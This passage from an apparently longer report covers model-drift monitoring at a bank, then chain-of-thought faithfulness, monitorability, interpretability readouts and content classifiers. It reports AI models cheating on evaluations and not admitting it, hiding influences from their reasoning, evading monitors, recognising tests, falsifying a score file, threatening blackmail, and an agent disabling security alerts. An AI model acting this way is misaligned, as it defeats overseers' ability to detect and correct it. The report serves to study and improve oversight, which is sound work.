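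The formula uses the live attributions only to rank the features. If the location's share grew from 0.5 to 0.9 and the order stayed the same, the score would still be 1. The threshold of 0.9 is also more sensitive for some models than for others. With training attributions of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, even a complete reversal of the order scores 0.97, so the alarm could never go off. In the college-admissions example in *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, by Amazon's cloud business AWS, the training attributions are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05, and a reversal scores 0.69. Nigenda and colleagues introduce the 0.9 without justifying it, and their case study tests bias alarms, not attribution alarms. A bank that uses this method should first calculate the scores for a few changes it would want to detect.

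AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* explains that an alert's log entry does not identify which feature drifted, because the score combines all of them. The sample message is also confusing, since it reads that a drift of 0.76 "exceeds threshold 0.9" when the score has fallen below the threshold. To find the cause, staff can check the separate global value that the service publishes for each feature, as described in AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*.

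AWS closed the service to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, with the alert threshold still at 0.90, but AWS plans no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source replacements that compute the PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for every input feature. The version for batch predictions raises an alert by default when more than 30% of the features drift. For a payment model with 30 features, at least ten would have to drift, so a large change in the merchant's location alone would not raise an alert. Another version sets the limit at 5% and also raises an alert if any feature the customer has marked as critical drifts.

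The migration guide says the replacements cover attribution drift, but its instructions cover only data quality, model quality and bias. For attributions, AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises customers to run SHAP themselves on a schedule and treat the results as another drift metric. The bank would then have to choose its own comparison and threshold.

### Explanation shift

Mougan and colleagues propose comparing the attributions of individual decisions instead of one average per feature. The bank could take 5,000 payments from a reference period that the model was not trained on and 5,000 from this week. It computes the attributions for all 10,000 and labels the reference payments 0 and the live ones 1. It then trains a second model, the detector, on half of the payments to predict the label from the attributions, and tests it on the other half.

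The result is the detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen live payment as more likely to be live than a randomly chosen reference payment. If the AUC is about 0.5, the detector can't tell the two periods apart and the bank has no evidence of a shift. If it is clearly higher, the model is treating live payments differently from reference payments. Because the detector is a logistic regression, its coefficients also show which features' attributions have changed. The detector can pick up changes that the ranking method misses, such as a growing contribution from the merchant's location that leaves the order of the features unchanged.

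The researchers tested this on artificial data with three features, gradually raising the correlation between two of them. They compared a detector trained on attributions with detectors trained on the raw inputs and on the predictions, with statistical tests on inputs and outputs, and with an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The attribution detector was more sensitive than the measures based on predictions, and its coefficients correctly identified the two correlated features. Part of its advantage over the raw-input detector may come from the choice of detector, because a logistic regression on raw inputs detects differences in their averages, and a change in correlation alone doesn't affect those averages.

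A test on real data used US census records to train a model that predicts whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes. The training data came from California in 2014, and the live data came from each state and Puerto Rico in 2018. The shift was smallest for California and largest for Puerto Rico, where it was driven mainly by citizenship status. This is plausible but unremarkable, because the census gives people born in Puerto Rico their own citizenship code, and a simple count of the codes would have revealed the same change.

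The test shows that the model treated people in Puerto Rico differently, but not that its predictions there were worse. Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot predict a loss of accuracy or detect concept drift, since both require knowing the correct answers. Mougan Navarro also uses the detector to compare two social groups instead of two periods. The bank could use this comparison to check whether its loan model relies on different factors for younger and older applicants, without waiting for any defaults.

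### When an important feature shifts harmlessly

A shift in an important feature does not always reduce accuracy. Suppose the payment model treats all amounts above €500 alike, and the typical large payment rises from €800 to €1,200. The amount is important and has clearly shifted, but every score stays the same. For this reason, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, object to assuming trouble whenever an important feature drifts. They also argue that nobody has established when a change in attributions reliably signals a drop in performance.

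An alternative, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), estimates how much a shift has increased the model's errors and divides the increase among the features. It first matches each live case to a similar reference case using optimal transport, a method that pairs up two sets of points at the lowest total distance. It then assumes the live case has the same correct answer as its match.

Say a live payment scores 0.60 and its match from January, which was legitimate, scored 0.10. If the live payment is legitimate too, the model's error has grown by 0.50. XPE gives the January payment the live values one feature at a time. With only the new location the score is 0.50, and with only the new amount it is still 0.10. XPE then averages each feature's effect over both orders of making the changes, as SHAP does, and assigns 0.45 of the increase to the location and 0.05 to the amount. An engineer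 would therefore look at the location data first.

XPE's weak point is that it judges the model's score for a new payment by the known answer for a similar earlier one. If the probability of fraud differs between matched payments by at most 0.03, the estimated error is off by at most 0.06. The method suits problems such as a broken camera or a faulty data feed, which change the input but not the correct answer. It does not suit the bank's case, in which criminals moved to small purchases because such purchases had looked legitimate. XPE would match their payments to honest ones from January and count the model's low scores as correct.

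Decker and colleagues compared XPE with two simpler methods. One measures how far the attributions of a live case differ from those of its match, and the other uses the ordinary attributions of the features that have drifted. On four image datasets with eight kinds of simulated camera damage, they reversed the damage in parts of the image and checked how well each method's scores correlated with the actual change in error. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.82 for XPE and from about −0.04 to 0.32 for the simpler methods, where most were close to zero.

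The results were much weaker for tables of data, which matter more to a bank. The researchers deleted 25% of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's average, and compared the importance assigned to that column with the actual change in error. Across four datasets and two types of model, XPE's correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.43, and seven of the eight were 0.12 or lower. The two simpler methods scored between −0.15 and 0.10, and XPE did better than both in all eight cases. Even so, XPE's correlations were too low for a bank to rely on it to find the cause of a problem.

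The experiments test whether a method identifies the features doing harm, not whether it raises an alarm when accuracy falls. They support the warning that a large change in a feature's attributions is a poor guide to how much harm that feature is doing, but they do not show how often SageMaker's alerts or Mougan's detector would be wrong.

### Stable rankings and falling performance

*FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) claims that attributions from TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for tree-based models, can also look stable while a model's reliability collapses. FMMO is a monitoring framework that recommends an audit if any of four checks finds a change. One check compares the top features according to TreeSHAP. Another compares the top features of a global surrogate, a single decision tree trained to imitate the model. The third looks for drift in all the inputs together, and the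 fourth estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence.

Zafar and colleagues trained random forests and XGBoost models on data about consumer spending, criminal reoffending (COMPAS), German credit and crime in US communities, and on a synthetic dataset. They then added random noise to the test data or rescaled and shifted the features. In another test, they trained on spending data from 2017 to 2019 and used data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, as the live data. The table below shows some of the results. AUC is on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The last two columns show how many of the top five features stayed in the top five and, in brackets, how many kept their exact place.

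| Data and model | Change | AUC before and after | TreeSHAP | Surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending, random forest | Noise | 87.0 → 87.0 | 5 (5) | 2 (1) |
| German credit, random forest | Noise | 75.7 → 75.7 | 5 (5) | 5 (3) |
| Consumer spending, XGBoost | Rescaling | 85.4 → 79.5 | 5 (5) | 5 (1) |
| Synthetic, random forest | Noise | 94.7 → 84.6 | 5 (5) | 4 (4) |
| Community crime, XGBoost | Rescaling | 89.4 → 81.4 | 4 (1) | 2 (0) |

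The third and fourth rows support the claim, because performance fell by 6 and 10 points while TreeSHAP's top five stayed in the same order. But these are exceptions. TreeSHAP's top five were unchanged in nine of the 22 runs, and in the other seven of those nine the AUC fell by less than 1.5 points. When a model performs as well as before, a stable ranking is the right result. (Two of the published scores, an order agreement of 33% and an overlap of 56%, are impossible for lists of five features, so the table needs some caution.)

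The surrogate tree changed in all 22 runs, including those in which performance did not fall, and FMMO recommended an audit every time. Every run contained drift, so the experiment cannot show how often the framework would raise a false alarm. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on detecting real drift and that false alarms could wear staff out. The risk is considerable with a surrogate, because small differences in the data can produce a very different decision tree. A bank could measure this by training one surrogate on each of two random halves of its January payments. If the top features of these two trees differ as much as January's differ from April's, the surrogate's alarm is not evidence of drift.

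Zafar and colleagues' explanation for TreeSHAP's stability is also doubtful. They say it alters a case slightly and fits a simple model to the results, but that is how LIME works. The stability more likely arises because they average the absolute attributions and keep only the top few features, which loses detail. SageMaker's ranking shares this step. Mougan's detector uses the full attributions and might have found a change in the same data, but Zafar and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

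Their most worrying result concerns fairness. When they injected strong drift into age and race in the COMPAS data, overall accuracy fell by only about four points in each group. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flagged, rose from 37.8% to 70.4% in the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the privileged group. The gap between the groups grew from 27.7 to 34.2 points. Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the drift, so checking that list would not have raised concern.

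The surrogate did not reveal the harm either. Age dropped out of its top five features, which signals a change but does not show who is harmed by it. Zafar and colleagues found the harm by calculating false positive rates, which requires knowing the correct answers. Until those are available, the bank can at least track the share of each group that its model flags.

### When an attribution alarm adds information

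Once the bank fixes the model, the explanation method and the comparison data, a case's attributions depend only on its inputs, so the distribution of attributions can change only if the distribution of inputs does. For a linear model, an attribution is the feature's distance from its average multiplied by a constant. If the bank converts the bins in the same way, the attribution's PSI equals the input's PSI. Attribution alarms then repeat the input alarms, except that they leave out features the model does not use.

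The alarm is more useful when features interact, because checks on one input at a time can miss a change in how the features combine. It also helps when the model itself has changed. The bank can store a few thousand old payments and recompute their attributions every week with the same settings. Since the payments never change, any difference must come from the model or the explanation software. This check takes little effort and can catch a wrong model version in service, which no input monitor can do.

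Reading the two kinds of alarm together tells staff where to look:

| Input alarm | Attribution alarm | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A feature that the model relies on has shifted. The attributions show how much it moves the scores, but not whether accuracy has fallen. |
| Yes | No | The model ignores the feature or treats the old and new values alike, or the attribution check is too coarse. |
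| No | Yes | Features are combining in new ways, or the model or the explanation settings have changed. |
| No | No | Neither check has found a change, but concept drift is still possible. |

The bank's fraud problem in April belongs in the last row. The 200 fraudulent payments a day were 0.2% of all payments. If all of them had moved from the "over €100" bin to the "under €20" bin, the PSI would have been about 0.00003, compared with 0.041 for the ordinary change in spending in the earlier example. The attributions would have barely changed either, because the model treated the new frauds as it had always treated small purchases at ordinary shops. To find those frauds before customers complain, the bank has to investigate some payments that its model did not flag.

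## Whether a language model's stated reasoning can be scored

Feature attributions work well for the bank's payment model, which turns 30 features into one number, but poorly for its chat assistant. If the assistant reads 1,500 tokens (its instructions, a fee schedule and the customer's message) and writes a 200-token reply, a full set of attributions would contain 300,000 numbers, because the model predicts each token of the reply separately. That count excludes the influence of earlier words in the reply on later ones. Tests that remove one passage at a time can also miss the influence of a fee that the schedule states twice, just as they miss overlapping reasons for a loan refusal.

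For an agent, the step that matters may come long before the outcome. An assistant that opens the wrong account at step 3 may send a wrong letter at step 12. The attributions for the letter will point to the account data, not to the mistake at step 3.

Operators can instead score four things: the sources a reply cites, the reasons the model gives when asked, the reasoning it writes before answering (its chain of thought), and readings of its internal activity.

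### Citations and reasons given afterwards

Citations are the easiest to score. Suppose a reply about overdrafts makes five factual statements and cites a passage for four of them, and three of the four passages support what the reply says. Then

citation accuracy = supporting citations / all citations = 3/4

citation coverage = supported statements / all statements = 3/5

The bank needs both scores, because an assistant that cited a source for only its safest statement could have perfect accuracy. A judge model can compare statements with passages, but it makes errors, as any judge does.

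Neither score shows that the model used the passage. To test that, the bank can remove the passage and ask the question again. If the assistant still gives the fee as €12, the figure may come from its training or from another document. A customer mainly needs the fee to be right, so it is enough that the passage supports the answer, but an engineer who wants to know why the assistant keeps quoting last year's fee needs the removal test.

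Asking the model to explain itself afterwards is less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), when AISI asked the models about their conduct, they both admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not make up for the missing admissions, because some models wrote almost nothing about the step where they cheated.

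### Plausible, faithful and monitorable

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader. As with attributions, it is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. It is monitorable if it gives a monitor (a person or a program) enough evidence to detect the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

Suppose a bank employee asks the assistant whether to refund a €35 fee and adds "I think we should". The assistant recommends a refund. When the bank repeats the request without the remark, the assistant recommends against one, so the remark changed the answer. The table shows three explanations the assistant could have written, and whether each would help a monitor detect undue influence by employees.

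| Written reasoning | Plausible | Faithful | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The policy allows goodwill refunds for long-standing customers." | Yes | No | No |
| "The employee wants a refund, so I will recommend one." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The employee favours a refund, but I relied only on the policy, which allows it." | Yes | No | Yes |

The last explanation misstates the role of the remark, but it mentions the remark, which is enough for a monitor to send the case to a supervisor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that written reasoning can be useful evidence without being a faithful account. Conversely, a faithful record might be of no use to a monitor if it were 40,000 words long and full of private abbreviations.

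### How a faithfulness test works

The usual test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B, then asks again with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model still answers B, the hint had no visible effect and the tester discards the case. If the model switches to C, the tester checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which it does.

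In the best-known early results, from Anthropic in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had found that models trained to reason at length mention these hints significantly more often than other models.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family and training method predicted them better than size did. Rates also varied by type of hint, and models acknowledged hints about a user's opinion only 53.9% of the time.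 This is a concern for a bank whose customers often state the answer they hope for.

These rates depend on the classifier used to identify acknowledgements. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06). As with attribution scores, a vendor's figure therefore means little unless the vendor also reports which classifier and hints it used.

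The choice of text to classify matters even more. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler possible explanation is that answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of it. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

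Another objection is that a hint can shape the reasoning without appearing in it by name. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that Zaman and Srivastava compared the hint test with other measures of faithfulness. For some models, the other measures rated more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test as faithful. A low rate on the hint test therefore shows that the reasoning leaves out an influence, but not that the rest of the reasoning is invented. A high rate is also limited evidence, because it covers only the hints that the tester thought to plant.

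### How developers measure monitorability

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers measure it by giving a model tasks where certain facts about its behaviour are known, then asking a second model, the monitor, to work out those facts.

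OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test. Intervention tests add a hint or make another change, and a monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor must predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. OpenAI runs the tests with monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

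It summarises the results with the same two measures that describe a judge model's errors:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

If the monitor flags 80 of 100 answers that a hint influenced and 10 of 100 answers that no hint influenced, its score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores zero, and one that flags half the answers at random scores 0.25.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a different score for intervention tests. It allows for the fact that a model would sometimes have given the right answer without the hint:

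attributable share = (success rate with hint − success rate without) / success rate with hint

monitorability score = min(flagged share / attributable share, 1)

Suppose a model answers correctly in 40% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. Half of its successes with the hint are therefore due to it. If the monitor flags 30% of those successes, the score is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. This formula does not penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything gets the maximum score of 1.

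Chance can also distort the score. Wang and colleagues ran each test item four times and kept the questions on which the hint appeared to help. If a model gets a question right half the time with or without the hint, the hint will still appear to help in 36% of comparisons based on four runs of each version. The monitor will then lose points for missing an effect that doesn't exist. OpenAI uses a filter to make its estimates less sensitive to this noise, and it does not report an intervention result if fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

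Monitors usually do better when they can read a model's reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, they did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. But Exame reports an exception from a simulated security exercise. GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. When it also received the full written reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI has not explained the result or published the number of records. A plausible justification may have misled the monitor, or, as AISI suggests, models from the same family may share blind spots. Before a bank adds written reasoning to its monitor's input, it should therefore compare the monitor's results with and without that reasoning on cases with known answers.

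Test scores also may not carry over to live use. In a November OpenAI study that Exame describes, text from six models expressed suspicion of being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes of real use of the coding tool Codex.

### Why rewards for tidy reasoning spoil the signal

Suppose the bank trains its own assistant and subtracts points whenever the written reasoning mentions pressuring a customer to borrow. The assistant can avoid the penalty by no longer pressuring customers or by no longer writing about it, and the training rewards both equally.

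Suppose that before training, 100 replies in a test set pressure the customer, and the pressure is mentioned in the reasoning for 70 of them. After training, 95 replies still pressure the customer, but it is mentioned in the reasoning for only 10. The monitor's count has fallen by 86%, although the number of replies that pressure the customer has fallen by only 5%. The bank has also lost most of its ability to find the remaining cases.

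For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading written reasoning during training, but it disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear drop in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A small amount of grading may therefore do little harm, but nobody has established how much is safe.

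Training that rewards only answers can also cause a model's stated reasons to diverge from its behaviour. Young cites earlier research in which training increased a model's use of hints to earn rewards, while its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Learning to Be Monitored* develops three training methods meant to make a model's reasoning reveal when a planted change has influenced it. If the bank used such a method, it would have to test the assistant with kinds of cue that were absent from training, because the assistant might have learned to mention only the familiar ones.

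### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's written reasoning. Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes none, and left out evidence that the monitor needed. Most of the gap closed when the reasoning was longer, but it persisted on two tests. In one, about health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on seemingly independent grounds.

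Comparing the models at equal reasoning lengths understates the difference a customer would notice. At the medium effort setting, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on almost every test. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra, partly because its final answers on two tests mentioned the planted influence more often. OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to errors the monitor made when judging Sol.

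OpenAI also measured controllability, the ability to follow instructions about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented low controllability as reassuring. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives the range in that study as 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the Astra system card reports 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

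Controllability is an imperfect substitute for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship between them depended on the instruction and the test. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection.

Astra also needs written reasoning less often. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026, in Chinese) reports that Astra solved mathematics problems in AISI tests without writing any steps. The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had solved only problems that would take such a student at most six. In such cases, a monitor has no written reasoning to check. In tests by OpenAI and AISI, recent models instructed to avoid detection sometimes succeeded.

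The causes remain in dispute. Press reports said that Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers several times, allowing more computation per written word. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more worried about other companies taking the technique further than about Astra itself. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, which occurred during reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that some architectural changes help a model reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Architecture could therefore contribute to the loss of monitorability without explaining the rise in controllability.

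Wang and colleagues tested small looped models. When they doubled the number of loops in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, its monitorability score in a stress test dropped from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions. The score also fell on science and engineering questions but stayed fairly stable on five other tasks. But looped models as a group were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

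OpenAI justified the release by pointing to Astra's better behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. Lower monitorability could explain part of this improvement, because a monitor that finds less evidence raises fewer flags. The effect may be small, since these violations, such as deleting stored data without permission, are mostly visible in a model's actions, but the flag counts alone cannot show how large it is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the evidence of Astra avoiding monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. The trend extends beyond one company's tests. In AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected.

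### Reading internal activity

If a model can work something out without writing it down, reading its internal activity might reveal what the text leaves out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method for this, the Jacobian lens. At each layer and each position in the text, the lens lists the words that the model's activity there makes it more likely to write, now or later.

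The method first measures how a small change in the activity at layer ℓ affects the final layer, and averages this over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J_ℓ. To read the activity h_ℓ at one point in a live text, it computes

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the vector and W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activity into a score for each token. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts matters because it picks out what the activity generally leads the model to write, and not what it leads to in one particular sentence.

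Gurnee and colleagues also edited the activity to check that it affects the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in the readout but not in the question or the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a mention in written reasoning, because changing the stated step itself changed the answer.

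During a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file to make a system's results look better, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens readout as the model typed the false values. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not resort to blackmail, but its readout contained "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

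A readout is still hard to turn into a score. The basic method covers only concepts that fit into a single token. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and much routine processing bypasses them. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns, Claude named the wrong language but continued a passage in fluent Spanish. The words also need interpretation. "Leverage" appeared in the blackmail test as the model read about an affair, but at a bank the word could mean debt.

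No company is known to run the Jacobian lens on live traffic. Anthropic's examples come from experiments and the audit, and in September OpenAI listed monitoring based on internal activity among the alternatives it was still investigating for Astra. Simpler activation probes can serve as alarms, but a probe flags one type of content and does not explain an answer. A bank that rents a model through an API cannot see the model's internal activity. It could experiment with an open-weight model, since Anthropic has published the code and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

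### Scores for routine use

| Score | Use at the bank today | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy and coverage | Every day, on a sample of live replies | Shows support, not what produced the answer |
| Share of empty or very short reasoning | Every day, if the provider returns the reasoning | Shows how much there is to read, not whether it is faithful |
| Acknowledgement of planted cues | At intervals, on copies of past chats | Covers only the planted cues |
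| g-mean² | After each change of model or monitor | Needs cases with known answers |
| Reasons the model gives when asked | As a lead for an investigator | Often leaves out misconduct |
| Internal readings | Research and audits of open-weight models | Needs access to internal activity and expert interpretation |

Citation scores are the only ones in the table that most operators could compute on live replies now, because they require only the reply and its sources. Operators with access to the reasoning can also easily track its length. If the share of nearly empty reasoning rose from 5% to 30% after an update, the bank would know that its monitor had less reasoning to check, though simpler questions from customers could also cause the rise. The bank should never reward the assistant for longer reasoning, since the assistant could add length by padding. Asking for more reasoning effort is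 safer but costs more.

The planted-cue test has to run on copies of past chats, because the bank should not insert misleading remarks into real conversations. The test also needs a large sample. If the model acknowledges the cue in 60% of 40 switched answers, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 370 switched answers. Hints changed the answer in about 29% of runs in Young's experiment, and at that rate the bank would have to replay nearly 1,300 chats. It could do this every month or after an update, but not every day for every kind of cue.

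Much of this depends on access to the model's written reasoning. OpenAI monitors the reasoning and actions in all external use of Astra that involves tools, but outsiders may see less. Even Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for OpenAI, had no access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, a planted-cue test measures the summary, which may omit a cue that the original mentioned. The bank can still score citations and use its own log of tool calls to check what the assistant did.

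## Quick safety checks on inputs, outputs and agent actions

The bank can test its assistant's written reasoning only occasionally, but it can run safety heuristics, such as the search for card numbers in outgoing replies, on all or most live traffic because they need little computation.

### Blocking and reporting

A blocking check holds each reply or action until it passes. This adds a delay every time, and each false alarm inconveniences a customer. A reporting check runs alongside or afterwards and only alerts staff. It can take minutes without customers noticing, but the harm may be done before anyone reads the alert. The bank should block where mistakes are hard to undo, as with transfers to outside accounts, and report where it can still correct them, as with a wrong answer about opening hours. It can also use one check for both, for example by blocking replies that score above 0.95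 and sending those between 0.60 and 0.95 to an employee the next morning.

Before a new check starts blocking, the bank can run it in shadow mode, in which it scores live traffic but only records what it would have stopped. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the flag rate of Anthropic's newest classifiers this way. If a week's trial covers 70,000 chats and the check would have stopped 280, employees can read all 280 before any customer receives a refusal.

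OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also notes that blocking safeguards limit what a developer can learn about how a model would act without them. Similarly, when a bank refuses a payment or a loan, it may never learn whether the refusal was right. The payments for which it does know the right answer are then increasingly those that the check let through.

### Seven checks compared

| Check | What it reads | What it returns | Cost | Typical failure | Usual role |
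|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Features of a payment or message | Distance from past data | Very low | Misses harm that looks ordinary | Report |
| Low-confidence abstention | The model's own probabilities | An answer or a handover | Very low, plus employees' time | Misses confident mistakes | Block |
| Format and grounding | The reply and its sources | Pass or fail | Very low, or moderate if a model compares texts | Passes a genuine figure used wrongly | Block |
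| Action limit | A proposed tool call | Allow, deny or ask a person | Very low | Misses harm made up of permitted steps | Block |
| Content classifier | The message, the reply or both | Probability of a forbidden type of content | Moderate, because a second model runs | Misses disguised content, flags harmless questions on nearby topics | Block or report |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activity | A probability for each token or message | Almost none, given access to the model | Errs on text unlike its training examples | First stage of a longer check |
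| Session review | The record of an agent's whole task | A finding with a severity level | High | Comes late or lacks context | Report |

An unfamiliar-input check measures how far a new case lies from the data that the model learned from. For several features together, the bank can use the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the new case, μ holds the averages and Σ records how the features vary, separately and together. Suppose income and spending have a correlation of 0.8 among loan applicants. An applicant two standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 4.4. Another has the same income but spends two standard deviations less than average, and for this applicant D² is 40. If both features follow a normal distribution, only 1% of applicants exceed 9.2, so the bank would send the second case to an employee. The applicant may simply be well paid and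 frugal. Conversely, the criminals' small purchases in April would have passed this check easily.

With low-confidence abstention, the model makes no decision when its own probability is too low. Suppose the bank's software sorts 10,000 messages a day by topic and gets 470 wrong. It reports at least 80% confidence for 8,500 messages, of which 170 are wrong, and the other 1,500 contain the remaining 300 errors. Passing those 1,500 to employees lets them catch nearly two thirds of the errors by reading 15% of the messages. The bank should first check on past cases that the software is right about 80% of the time when it reports 0.80. Confidence is harder to interpret for free text. A language model's probabilities describe its choice of words, so it splits probability between "the fee is €12" and "you pay €12" although they mean the same. The model can also give a high probability to an outdated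 fee from last year's schedule.

Format checks test whether an output has the right shape. For example, an international bank account number contains two check digits, chosen so that the whole number, with its letters converted to digits, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Checking the remainder catches any single mistyped digit, but a random number of the right length still passes about once in 97 tries. Grounding checks compare a reply with its sources. The simplest version requires every amount in the reply to appear in the fee schedule. If the assistant gives the €12 card replacement fee as the overdraft fee, the reply still passes. Catching that mistake requires a judge model or an employee.

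Action limits apply to what an agent does. The bank already limits each refund to €25, but 40 such refunds come to €1,000, so it also needs a limit on the total per customer and per day. Limits on single actions also miss other patterns, such as an assistant looking up 300 customers' addresses one at a time. The bank should also prevent the agent from changing alarm settings. OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal agents disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it interpreted the instruction as including monitoring notifications.

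### Content classifiers in production

A content classifier is a model that detects one type of content, such as help with making weapons. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The original system, from 2025, used one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's replies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it increased the computing required by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. At that rate, the bank's assistant would refuse 38 of its 10,000 daily chats.

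A reply can look harmless when a classifier checks it without the message that prompted it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the two together while the model is still writing. They then reduced the computation the system needs in two steps. Red-teamers, people paid to look for ways around the safeguards, tested each system with eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a weakness as high-risk if one method drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

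| System | Computing cost (first system = 1) | High-risk weaknesses found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 1 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 1.5 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.009 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | About 0.28 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.009 |
| Activation probe, then a probe and classifier together | About 0.04 | Not directly comparable here | Lowest of the four |

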